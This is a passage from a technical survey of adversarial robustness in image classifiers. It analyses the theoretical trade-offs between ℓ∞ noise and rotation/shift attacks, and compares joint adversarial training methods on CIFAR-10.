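An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2μ = 0.06 reverses that ranking. The attacker subtracts 0.06$y$ from every weak feature, which moves each mean from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$, the value for the opposite class. The average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still 95% accurate.

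Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under the attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can keep at most 19% under attack. To see why, take 1,000 unaltered examples. In about 50 of them the strong feature points to the wrong class. The classifier makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of these 50 right, which means siding with the weak features against the strong one. The attacker then gives the other 950 examples the same appearance, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other, except that now the strong feature is right. The classifier sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time here too, so it gets at most 190 of the 950 right. (The remaining 50 examples can't raise this limit.)

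### Letting the attacker move the strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh added rotations and shifts to this model by placing the features on a square grid, like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing that a classifier could use, and the attacker gains only by moving the strong feature. A rotation or shift is therefore modeled as a swap between the strong feature and the feature at one of $N$ reachable positions, including its own. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N$ = 7 × 7 = 49.

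They also make the strong feature noisy, with mean $y$ and variance $1/\alpha^2$, where α is a constant and μ = α/√d. If the feature were always 1 or −1, a classifier could look for that value to find the feature after a move.

With α = 2, 200 weak features and $N$ = 49, the ℓ∞ bound of 2μ is about 0.28, and simple classifiers have these error rates:

| Classifier | Error under ℓ∞ noise | Error under swaps | Average |
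|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the strong feature | 8% | almost 100% | 54% |
| Adds up the weak features at unreachable positions | 96% | 4% | 50% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands noise but fails under swaps. Nearly half of the 48 weak features the attacker can choose from have the wrong sign, and the attacker can put one of these in the strong feature's place. The classifier that adds up weak features ignores every position the strong feature can reach, so swaps can't affect it. But noise can make its features indicate the wrong class, as in the original model.

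A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Theorem 2 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper rules this out when the attacker can reach many positions. For any classifier, linear or not,

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under noise}+\text{error under swaps}\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where the last term is at most some constant times 1/√N. As $N$ grows, no classifier does much better on average than one that ignores the image. For the example above, they estimated numerically that the average error can't go below about 42.5%. The limit also applies to a union attack, where the attacker picks the more damaging option for each example and so does at least as well as either attack alone.

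The proof shows that the two attacks can make examples from opposite classes look alike. Noise gives a class +1 example a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. A class −1 example starts with everything pointing to −1, so the swap attacker only needs to make its strong feature point to +1. Two swaps nearly achieve this:

1. The attacker swaps the strong feature with the feature at a randomly chosen reachable position. One slightly unusual value among $N$ noisy ones is hard to notice, so the result is almost indistinguishable from an example with only weak features. The same would be true if the strong feature had pointed to +1 from the start.
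2. The attacker then runs the scrambling backwards, as if the strong feature had pointed to +1. This means choosing one of the $N$ positions at random, with a preference for values that look like a strong feature of class +1, and swapping that value into the original place.

The error in each step is of order 1/√N. After both steps, the rotated class −1 example is nearly indistinguishable from the noisy class +1 example, but a classifier must label them differently to be right on both. Any gain in accuracy against noise therefore comes with a roughly equal loss against swaps, and the two accuracies add up to barely more than 100%.

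The limit would be exact if the attacker could change the strong feature's value instead of moving it. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an ℓ1 attacker, whose total change across all features is bounded. A total change of 2 is enough to turn a strong feature of 1 into −1, and every classifier then has an average error of at least 50% across ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

### Using both attacks on the same example

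An attacker might also apply noise and a rotation to the same image. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 4 concerns an attacker who must split a budget between them. If a share β goes to the rotation, the strong feature can reach only β$N$ positions, and the noise bound falls to (1 − β)ε. The theorem covers linear classifiers, which classify by the sign of a score $w^{\mathsf T}x+b$. If every weight is positive, the strong feature has the largest weight, and $N > 2$, then the attacker who splits the budget causes strictly more errors than one who must choose a single attack for each example.

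The proof constructs an example that the classifier gets right under either attack alone but wrong under the mixture. If scores are measured in units of the most damage that full noise can do, full noise lowers a class +1 example with a score of 1.1 to 0.1. The example is built so that the worst swap needs only one alternative position and also lowers the score by exactly 1, to 0.1. With $N$ = 49, the mixed attacker uses 2/49 of the budget on the swap and keeps 47/49 of the noise. The score falls to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, so the classifier is wrong.

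Mixing two kinds of ℓp noise gives no such advantage. Against a linear classifier, half the noise budget does half the damage, so a mixture never does more damage than the stronger attack alone. The damage from a rotation isn't proportional to its budget, because one short move may do all of it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the advantage, and it could be very small.

Rowe and colleagues removed the need to split. Their composed attacker makes a full swap and then adds noise up to the full bound. They prove that no linear classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy, under these conditions:

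- the data follow the original toy distribution, with $p$ of at least 0.5 and $d$ features in total;
- μ is at least 1/√d, and the noise bound is 2μ;
- the strong feature can reach $N=d/8$ positions;
- there are at least 24 features;
- the classifier has no constant term $b$.

The proof shows that the best linear classifier gives equal weight to all $N$ positions that the strong feature can reach and no weight to the others. Weight on the unreachable positions would hurt the classifier, because noise makes the weak features there point to the wrong class. Among the reachable positions, the attacker would move the strong feature to any with zero weight, or to the one with the smallest weight if the weights were unequal.

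Adding up those features dilutes the strong one. After the noise, the $N-1$ weak features contribute −(N − 1)μ on average, and a correct strong feature contributes 1 − 2μ. The total is

$$1-(N+1)\mu$$

in the direction of the right label. If this is negative, the classifier is wrong more than half the time. With 1,024 features, one for each pixel position in a CIFAR-10 image, μ can be as small as 1/32. The theorem's 128 positions then give 1 − 129/32 ≈ −3. The 49 positions reachable by shifts alone would be enough, at about −0.56. (A sign slip in the published proof means that the argument needs about 47 features, not 24, which doesn't matter for images.)

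Rowe and colleagues note that deep enough networks may escape this limit. Such networks could not escape it by much on Tramèr and Boneh's version of the data, because Theorem 2 covers every classifier and a composed attacker can always leave out one of the two changes. The theorem does not establish the limit for real images. The next section gives the accuracies reached by networks trained against both attacks.

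### Keeping the strong feature in place

Kamath and colleagues model rotation differently. Their strong feature sits at the centre of the image, so a rotation moves only the weak features. To make this movement matter, they give the weak features a pattern of signs. Feature $t$ has mean $2c_t y/\sqrt d$, where each $c_t$ is +1 or −1. A rotation shifts all the weak features along their list by the same amount, for example a quarter of the list's length for 90°. The rotation is random, so "spatial accuracy" here is an average, not a worst case.

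The pattern allows accuracy under rotation to differ from clean accuracy. For a suitable pattern and value of $p$, the best classifier for upright examples has at least 97% accuracy on them but at most 85% after a rotation. In the original toy distribution, these accuracies would be equal because the weak features are interchangeable.

Theorem 2 in Kamath's paper concerns noise of up to 4/√d, again twice the weak features' mean. It has two halves:

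$$\text{adversarial accuracy}\ge 1-\eta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{spatial accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\eta$$

$$\text{spatial accuracy}\ge 1-\eta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{adversarial accuracy}\le 1-\frac{1-p}{p}(1-\eta)$$

The severity of the conflict implied by the upper line depends on $p$. With $p$ = 0.7 and η = 0.1, the line caps spatial accuracy at 0.1 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 23% for any classifier with 90% adversarial accuracy. With $p$ = 0.95 and the same η, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9, or 190%, so it does not limit spatial accuracy.

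The 23% is misleading too, because no classifier has 90% adversarial accuracy when $p$ is 0.7. An attacker who uses half the noise budget can centre every weak feature on zero, which removes all their information about the label. The strong feature is the only one left, and it matches the label 70% of the time. Adversarial accuracy therefore can't exceed $p$. Reaching 90% requires a $p$ of at least 0.9, and the cap on spatial accuracy is then at least 90%.

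One simple classifier does well against both attacks in this model when $p$ is high. It uses only the strong feature, which noise can't flip and rotation doesn't move, so its accuracy is $p$ under either attack (95% when $p$ = 0.95). In Tramèr and Boneh's model, the same classifier fails on almost every example once the attacker can move the strong feature.

The paper's *Supplementary Material* even contains a result that points away from conflict. With four possible orientations, spatial accuracy is at least three quarters of adversarial accuracy. The noise bound is large enough to turn the upright pattern into any rotated one, so a classifier that withstands all such noise also withstands the rotations. (Applied to every orientation, this argument implies that spatial accuracy is at least as high as adversarial accuracy.)

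The lower line of the theorem describes a real loss of adversarial accuracy. At $p$ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy can have at most 61% adversarial accuracy, when 70% would otherwise be possible. Such classifiers exist, at least in a version with two orientations whose patterns agree in half their places. In that version, adding the two patterns gives a linear classifier with about 92% spatial accuracy. The strong feature alone is right only 70% of the time, so to do better on rotated examples the classifier has to use weak features, and noise can make those features indicate the wrong class. This is close to the conflict between accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness that Tsipras and colleagues described. At $p$ = 0.95, the loss disappears for a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy.

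### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Singla and colleagues took another approach, with no random features. They asked what a linear classifier gives up if it must assign every circular shift of an image to the same class. Their answer is that it can use only the image's total brightness, in the scaled form

$$f_{\mathrm{dc}}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

where $d$ is now the number of pixels. The gap it can leave between two classes, called the margin, is the smallest difference in this quantity between an image of one class and an image of the other.

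This is because shifting an image moves its pixels under different weights. Averaged over all shifts, the score depends only on the image's total brightness and the total of the weights. Unequal weights make the score vary around that average, which can only narrow the gap, so the best choice is to make all the weights equal.

One example uses two images with a grey background of value 0. One image has a single white dot (+1), and the other has a black dot (−1) in the same place. An ordinary linear classifier can use the value of that pixel directly and has a margin of 2 in ℓ2 distance. A shift-invariant linear classifier has a margin of 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels, which is 0.0625 for an image of 1,024 pixels.

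The effect is even larger under an ℓ∞ bound. An attacker has to change the dot by 1 to fool the ordinary classifier, but can fool the invariant one by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by just over 1/1,024, which brings the total brightness below zero. This is about 1/32 of the usual bound of 8/255.

Neural networks can show the same effect. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, a two-layer shift-invariant network with infinitely many filters has the same decision boundary for these two images as the invariant linear classifier. They also trained finite networks on the two images. Making the fully connected network misclassify an image took a change of length close to 1, compared with about 1/√d for the shift-invariant network.

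However, a shift-invariant classifier can be more robust than this. For example, it could add the brightest and darkest pixel values and answer "white dot" if the sum is positive. The sum is 1 for the white-dot image and −1 for the black-dot image, wherever the dot is, so noise has to change pixels by at least 0.5 to alter the answer. The small margin therefore comes from combining invariance with a linear boundary, or with training that produces one, not from invariance alone. This fits the experiments with artificial signals described earlier, where the shift-invariant network was less robust on random signals but more robust on waves.

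### What exact invariance implies

The earlier argument by Kamath and colleagues about quarter turns rules out one form of conflict, in which an exactly invariant classifier is robust on upright images but fragile on rotated ones. If a perturbation fools the classifier on an upright image, the turned perturbation has the same size and fools it on the turned image, and vice versa. In the two-dot example, the linear invariant classifier is equally fragile wherever the dot appears.

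For a 10° rotation, the argument holds in only one direction. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, and an average can't be larger than its largest member. A perturbation that fools an exactly invariant classifier on the original image therefore stays within the bound when rotated with the image, and still fools the classifier. But a perturbation of the rotated image may have no counterpart on the original, because interpolation loses information. For example, interpolation would largely average away a pattern as fine as a chessboard of noise, so no perturbation of the original may be able to produce one. The classifier is therefore at least as easy to fool on rotated images as on upright ones, and possibly easier.

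### How closely photographs match the toy data

Interpolation is also a problem for Tramèr and Boneh's proof. Their swap moves the strong feature intact and leaves the other values unchanged. A real shift by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically would spread the strong feature over four pixels, at a quarter of its strength in each. It would also halve the standard deviation of the weak features and make neighbouring ones similar. A classifier could use these traces to detect the shift.

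I think a bigger difference is that the toy data contain nothing that shows which way up an image is, though this is hard to see from the formulas.

In a photograph, a tilted horizon or black triangles in the corners can reveal the angle of rotation, and a network could learn to allow for it. The swap attacker in the proof also relies on searching the neighbourhood for one misleading value and putting it where the strong feature was. An attacker limited to real rotations can't do this, because a rotation moves every pixel by a fixed rule.

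The theorems also rest on different assumptions about what rotation does to the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh let it move and find an almost total conflict, while Kamath and colleagues keep it fixed and find a much milder one. Photographs have no single pixel that acts as the strong feature. If the strong evidence for "ship" is the shape of a hull, a rotation moves the hull but doesn't hide it among other pixels, so neither model fits well.

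Tramèr and Boneh write that the toy distributions in their theorems are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the toy features. If so, the theorems describe how a network could come to trade one kind of robustness for the other. The theorems do not set an upper limit on the accuracy that a CIFAR-10 network could reach against both kinds of attack.

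There is some evidence that networks rely on weak features in CIFAR-10. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet against ℓ∞ perturbations, its clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with no perturbation to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. A network that had to give up useful but fragile features would show this pattern. Tsipras and colleagues add that accuracy could fall this way even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, since current networks might still rely on fragile features for their accuracy.

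Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that this trade-off is not inherent in the images. In the toy distribution the classes overlap, so noise can make an example of one class identical to an example of the other. In CIFAR-10, Yang et al. found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, and the smallest from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. Perturbing each image by 0.031 can't make two images that far apart identical.

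They also prove that whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every perturbation up to $r$. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. For a distance of 0.212, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual bound. The proof assumes knowledge of every image each class can contain, which a sample of 60,000 doesn't provide, so the proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier.

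Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the accuracy that networks lose in practice. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on about 93% of its training images, but this robustness generalized poorly, and the network withstood PGD on only 43.5% of test images.

Their measurements cover only unrotated images. Whether the two attacks conflict depends on the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes when both images may be rotated and shifted. If this distance is above 2 × 8/255 ≈ 0.063 for the images in CIFAR-10, some classifier labels all of them correctly even under the composed attack.

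## Training one network against both attacks

A network trained against only one of the two attacks usually fails under the other, which may be because its training didn't include the other attack. Several teams have therefore trained CIFAR-10 networks on both. These networks do much better against the pair than networks trained on one attack, though each of the latter is still more accurate under the attack it was trained on. The apparent size of this remaining gap depends a good deal on how one combines the two attacks into a single score.

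### Average, union and composed accuracy

Average accuracy is the mean of a network's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and its accuracy under rotation and shift. Union accuracy is the share of images that survive both attacks when the attacker tries them separately. Composed accuracy is the share that survive an attacker who rotates and shifts the image and then adds an ℓ∞ perturbation. In the notation used earlier, this attacker may produce

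$$\mathcal{A}^{\infty\circ\mathrm{RT}}(x)=\bigcup_{x'\in\mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{RT}}(x)}\mathbb{B}_\infty(x',\varepsilon)$$

which is an ℓ∞ ball around every permitted rotation and shift of the image.

Suppose we test a network on ten images. It classifies images 1 to 6 correctly under the ℓ∞ attack and images 3 to 10 correctly under rotation and shift. Its average accuracy is (60% + 80%)/2 = 70%. It withstands both attacks only on images 3 to 6, so its union accuracy is 40%. An attacker who combines both attacks on the same image might fool the network on three of those four, which would leave 10%.

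A network can classify an image correctly under each attack alone and still misclassify it under the composed attack, because the effects of the two attacks can add up, as with the linear classifiers discussed earlier.

Union accuracy also depends on whether the same images fail under both attacks. With accuracies of 60% and 80%, it can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In general,

$$a_\infty+a_{\mathrm{RT}}-1\ \le\ a_{\mathrm{union}}\ \le\ \min(a_\infty,a_{\mathrm{RT}})$$

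and composed accuracy can't exceed union accuracy.

A high average accuracy over several attacks can hide near-total failure. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports a CIFAR-10 network that averages about 44% over twelve attacks but scores below 1% when the attacker may choose among them.

### Training on the worse attack or on both

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several attacks at once. Both start by attacking each training image with PGD and, separately, with worst-of-10 rotations and shifts. "Max" training then uses only the altered image with the higher loss, while "avg" training uses both and averages their losses. If an image has a loss of 0.4 under PGD and 2.0 under rotation, max training uses 2.0 and avg training uses the mean, 1.2. Max training therefore targets union accuracy, while avg training targets average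 accuracy. Both methods run every attack on every image, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

They trained the same wide ResNet as in their single-attack experiments, with the same ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, and again tested on 1,000 images.

| Training | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift only | 41.3% | 0.0% |
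| Both, avg | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, max | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The two methods are practically tied, since the half-point difference in union accuracy is only five images. Joint training is much better than either kind of specialised training.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the remaining trade-off by comparing the max network with a hypothetical network that matches each specialist on that specialist's own attack. The specialists score 71.0% under ℓ∞ perturbations and 82.5% under rotation and shift, so the hypothetical network's union accuracy could be at most 71.0%, about 5 points more than the max network's.

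That gap isn't good evidence of a trade-off by itself, because 71.0% assumes that every image that fails under rotation also fails under noise. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, a network that matched both specialists would have a union accuracy of only 53.5%, and 65.7% is well within that range. The average accuracy under the two attacks is a better test because overlap doesn't affect it. Matching both specialists would give an average of 76.75%, and the joint networks fall about 4 points short. If that difference holds up over repeated training runs, the trade-off is real but small. In the toy model where Tramèr and Boneh proved that the attacks conflict, no classifier's average can get far above 50%.

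The average and union scores also show how much the failures overlap. An image classified correctly under only one attack counts as half in the average and not at all in the union, so the share of such images is twice the difference between the scores. For the max network, that is 2 × (72.4 − 65.7) = 13.4%. About 66% of images are classified correctly under both attacks and 21% under neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are inherently easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

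Both joint networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. The networks evidently have enough capacity to fit both kinds of altered image. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorize more because they fail to find features that withstand both attacks.

### What the black corners give away

The 4-point shortfall has an odd feature, which Tramèr and Boneh mention in a footnote: a very simple program would avoid it. Their rotations leave black pixels at the edges of the picture. The program could look for those pixels, send images that have them to the rotation specialist, and send all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. Each specialist would then face only its own attack, and the average would reach the full 76.75%. (Union accuracy could still fall short of 71.0%, because the specialists may fail on different images.)

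So the loss in average accuracy on this test is avoidable. Avg training optimizes for exactly this score but still didn't find the rule, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a possible sign of a limitation in adversarial training.

I think the footnote reveals at least as much about the test. A program that identifies the attack from an image's black corners has learned nothing about recognising a tilted ship in noise. Those corners would be missing from a photo taken with a tilted camera, which shows more of the scene there, and from a rotated image with mirrored fill. The switch would also fail if the attacks were combined. A rotated image with added noise would go to the rotation specialist, which has no resistance to noise, and the ℓ∞ specialist would do little better with it.

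### Splitting the budget between noise and rotation

Tramèr and Boneh also tested their max networks against the split-budget attacker described earlier. On real images, an attacker who gives a share β of the budget to rotation and shift can turn the image by up to 30β degrees, shift it by up to 3β pixels and change each pixel value by up to (1 − β)ε. With β at one half, these limits are 15°, 1.5 pixels and 2/255. The attack draws random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, runs an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image and keeps the worst result.

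Mixing noise and rotation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% under the union attack to 56.0%. For a network trained against two kinds of pixel noise, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, mixing those two lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The difference fits the paper's theorem that mixing in a rotation helps an attacker against linear classifiers, while mixing two kinds of noise does not. On handwritten digits, mixing noise and rotation lowered accuracy even more, from 83.8% to 62.6%.

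Because the attack samples rotations at random, a more thorough search might lower these figures further. They already show that a network can do well against either attack alone and still be weak against a combination of the two, each at half strength.

### Rowe's alternating training

Rowe and colleagues objected that splitting the budget limits the attacker for no good reason. A rotated image with the full 8/255 of noise looks to a person just like the rotated image without it. They therefore gave the attacker both budgets in full, and trained wide ResNets with several versions of TRADES that differ only in the altered images they use:

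- union training takes the PGD image or the worst-of-10 rotation, whichever changes the network's output more;
- composed training finds the worst of ten rotations and shifts and then runs PGD on that image;
- alternating training, which they call TRADES-All, picks at random for each image between an ℓ∞ perturbation, a rotation and shift, and a composed example.

The table gives their results for β = 6. Here β is the weight on robustness in TRADES, not a share of a budget. The averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

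| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Rotation and shift | Average | Union | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% | 35.8% | 10.55% | 3.52% |
| Rotation and shift only | 94.91% | 0.00% | 81.98% | 41.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Union | 84.72% | 50.66% | 77.39% | 64.0% | 49.86% | 14.25% |
| Composed | 82.77% | 39.84% | 68.01% | 53.9% | 38.62% | 19.40% |
| Alternating | 83.65% | 49.45% | 76.01% | 62.7% | 49.17% | 35.33% |

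Union training gives results similar to those in Tramèr and Boneh's study, even though the noise bound is about twice as large. Its average accuracy under the two attacks is 3.5 points below the 67.5% that the two specialists average, each on its own attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training alone, adding rotation lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by only 2.4 points and clean accuracy hardly at all. The network classifies 50.66% of images correctly under the noise, and nearly all of these (49.86% of all images) are also classified correctly under rotation.

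But that network's accuracy falls to 14.25% when an attacker combines both attacks. Alternating training raises this to 35.33% and lowers each of the other measures by about a percentage point. That is a very good tradeoff for a developer who expects combined attacks, though the network still fails on almost two thirds of images under them.

Strangely, training only on composed examples works much worse than alternating, even against the composed attack. Rowe's team suggest that alternating avoids over-optimizing for one kind of change. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a network would do badly on the kind of image it trained on. Lowering the weight on robustness to β = 3 raised the composed-trained network's composed accuracy to 25.79%, so the training may have been too hard at β = 6. On handwritten digits the gap was much smaller (61.74% for alternating against 58.21% for composed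 training), and at β = 1 composed training was ahead. With one run of each kind, I wouldn't conclude that composed examples are bad to train on.

Alternating training is also faster because it runs each attack on only two thirds of the images. On one graphics processor, it took about 30 hours, compared with 47 for composed training and 50 for union training.

### Why 35.33% may be too high

Rowe's composed attack uses a grid search to find the worst rotation and shift, then adds noise to only that transformed image with an ℓ∞ attack. Rowe's team call this "Worst-on-Worst" and acknowledge that it assumes the rotation that is worst on its own is also the worst starting point for noise.

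The rotation that most reduces the correct class's lead may not be the most harmful one once noise is added. Suppose a rotation of 20° cuts the lead to 0.3, and noise can then remove only 0.2, so the network still classifies the image correctly. A rotation of 12° might leave a lead of 0.4 at a point where the network is more sensitive to noise, which then removes 0.6 and causes a misclassification. The two-stage attack misses this because it adds noise only at the rotation that leaves the smallest lead.

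The true composed accuracy is therefore at most 35.33%, but how much lower it is remains unknown. Running the noise attack from every point on the grid would measure the gap. With 300 grid points and 20 PGD steps from each, this would take 6,000 steps per image, which is slow for the whole test set but practical for 1,000 images. A faster check would start from the ten worst rotations instead of only the worst one.

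The score also depends on the noise attack. The alternating network scored 40.24% with 20-step PGD in the second stage, about 5 points higher than with the stronger Adaptive AutoAttack.

### Training in sequence, and raising the difficulty gradually

Kamath and colleagues tried to add robustness to rotation to an ℓ∞-robust VGG16 network by training it further on rotated images, but this removed its ℓ∞ robustness. PGD training alone had given 44.88% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. After further training on random rotations of up to ±180°, that accuracy fell to 0.00%, and the network was indistinguishable from one trained without adversarial examples. When they reversed the order of training, the network lost its robustness to rotation instead.

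Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, offer an explanation in terms of how far the second stage moves the weights. Let $R$ be the average loss over two attacks, $\psi$ the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ the largest curvature of $R$. Near the starting weights, training on the second attack keeps the average loss from rising if the change in weights Δw satisfies

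$$\|\Delta w\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

With a gradient of length 1, an angle of 60° and a curvature of 10, the safe distance is 0.1. It shrinks as the angle between the two attacks' gradients grows, and at 90° it is zero. A full second stage of training can easily move the weights further than the safe distance. Switching between attacks every few steps keeps pulling the weights back, which may be part of why Rowe's alternating scheme works.

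Kamath's remedy is a curriculum called CuSP, which trains on both changes throughout but starts with easier versions. The trainer rotates each image by a random angle and then runs PGD on the rotated image. In one version, the limits on rotation and perturbation start at ±120° and 2/255, rise to ±150° and 4/255, and end at ±180° and 8/255. Each increase coincides with a cut in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

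| Training of VGG16 | Clean | Under ℓ∞ attack | Random rotation up to ±180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then rotations | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then PGD | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| PGD and ±180° rotations from the start | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| CuSP, raising both limits | 64.96% | 36.01% | 61.41% |
| Raising only the noise limit | 62.17% | 33.63% | 61.07% |
| Raising only the rotation limit | 58.08% | 35.57% | 55.54% |
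| Rotations first, then CuSP | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

Training with CuSP gives higher accuracy than training at full strength from the start, by 10 points on clean images, 3 under ℓ∞ attack and 8 under rotation. These are averages over repeated runs that varied by less than a point, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Starting with weak noise accounts for most of the gain in clean and rotated accuracy, and starting with a narrower range of angles accounts for most of the gain under ℓ∞ attack.

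Part of the accuracy loss in the earlier experiments therefore came from poor training rather than from combining the two. Some loss remains, since CuSP's ℓ∞ accuracy is still almost 9 points below that of PGD training without rotations. It is unclear how this carries over to an attacker limited to ±30°, because Kamath's team measured random rotations and noise on upright images, and they report neither union nor composed accuracy.

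### Choosing the weights automatically

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* treats the problem as balancing four losses: on clean images, under PGD, under a separate displacement of each pixel, and under a transformation of the whole image. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network has a lower loss on one of the four without a higher loss on another. Many networks are Pareto-optimal, so a developer has to choose among them by deciding how much each loss matters.

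The method picks the weights $\alpha_i$ afresh for every batch of images by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big]$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the three weighted attack losses must add up to a chosen number $r$. The formula favours weights that make the four contributions equal. For steady losses of 1, 2, 4 and 4, with $r$ = 1.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so each contributes 0.5. Max training does nearly the opposite and puts all the weight on whichever attack has the highest loss. A larger $r$ shifts weight from clean images to the attacks.

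The scores below are for CIFAR-10, and each is an average over several attack strengths.

| Training | PGD | Displacement of each pixel | Whole-image transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.82% | 9.34% | 57.28% |
| PGD only | 70.24% | 72.29% | 18.94% |
| Max | 52.04% | 85.31% | 40.06% |
| Avg | 49.68% | 79.88% | 64.98% |
| Pareto, $r$ = 4.0 | 51.65% | 80.38% | 66.36% |

Pareto training beats plain averaging on all three attacks, but only by 0.5 to 2 points. It makes more difference when one of the training attacks is too strong. With a PGD bound of 16/255 in training, clean accuracy was 56.39% with averaging and 79.69% with Pareto training at $r$ = 3.7. The Pareto network was also 16 points better against whole-image transformations, though 5 points worse against PGD. Hand-tuned fixed weights might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include them.

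The paper also claims a fundamental trade-off between pixel and rotation robustness, because PGD training lowered the last column from 57.28% to 18.94%. There is strong reason to doubt this, because the whole-image attack uses gradient steps. On Engstrom's networks, gradient steps produced the same kind of drop even though the grid search found a small gain.

The attack adjusts six numbers, which let it stretch and shear the image as well as rotate and shift it. Its limits are also loose. At the strongest setting, its 15 steps could shift an image by about 12 pixels, if coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as is usual. The scores therefore can't be compared with those for attacks limited to ±30° and ±3 pixels.

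Maps of which pixels most affect a network's output also support the trade-off. On a set of larger photographs, PGD-trained networks depended on a few pixels around the outlines of objects, while rotation-trained networks depended on pixels spread over the whole image. This shows that the two kinds of network work differently, but it doesn't rule out a network that does both.

### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

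Joint training methods from 2025 and 2026 cover many more attacks, but none appears to include a plain rotation and shift of the whole image. Wang and colleagues use a bandit method to train CIFAR-10 networks on 21 attacks, including artificial snow, JPEG compression and a whirlpool distortion. They cite rotation and ℓp noise as a classic example of conflicting attacks but do not test that pair.

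Their results suggest that adding rotation to such a list would require little extra computation, if rotation behaves like the other attacks. Averaging all 21 attacks at every step took about 47,000 seconds, while their method, which picks one attack per step according to recent progress, took 2,400. Average robust accuracy was 51.46% with averaging and 51.79% with their method, a difference within the variation between runs. Even picking attacks at random gave 51.41%.

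Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, built a switch similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, except that the network learns it. During training, the method groups the known attacks by which spatial frequencies stand out in the attacked images. A small classifier learns to predict the group from the image, and its prediction activates one of several sets of filters. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the network scored 13.6% under ℓ∞ perturbations and 37.4% under a colour attack. An earlier joint method scored 25.5% and 2.9%, so *TaFD* raised accuracy under the colour attack but nearly halved it under ℓ∞ perturbations. The switch might well recognise rotated images by their black corners, in which case its score would be as hard to interpret as the one in the footnote.

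They also prove that making a network insensitive to one kind of change can make it more sensitive to noise. To tell classes apart, the network's output must rise at some minimum rate along a useful direction $u$. If the output must also stay constant along certain other directions, the network can use only the part of $u$ perpendicular to them, so it needs a steeper gradient. In Euclidean geometry, the gradient grows by a factor of 1/sin φ, where φ is the angle between $u$ and the directions along which the output is constant. At 30° the gradient doubles, and at 80° it grows by less than 2%.

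The theorem is about colour changes, but the geometry would also apply to very small rotations. Rotation and shift account for only three of the 3,072 input directions, so the penalty could be small unless the useful direction lies close to them. The argument doesn't extend to a 30° rotation, and nobody seems to have measured the angle between the useful direction and those three for a CIFAR-10 network.

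Composed training has also spread to other tasks. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks by first editing a face, for example by changing its style, and then running PGD on the edited image. Rowe's composed examples are made in the same order, with a rotation instead of an edit. To reduce computation, *StyleAT* uses a weaker editing attack with only a few steps.

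## Proofs that a given network withstands rotation

Attacks give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while certificates give a lower limit. Each certificate proves that no change in a stated set alters the network's answer on a given image. If an attack fools a network on 30 of 100 images and a verifier proves the right answer on 60 others, worst-case accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

To cover the angles that a grid search skips, a verifier has to reason about whole ranges of angles at once.

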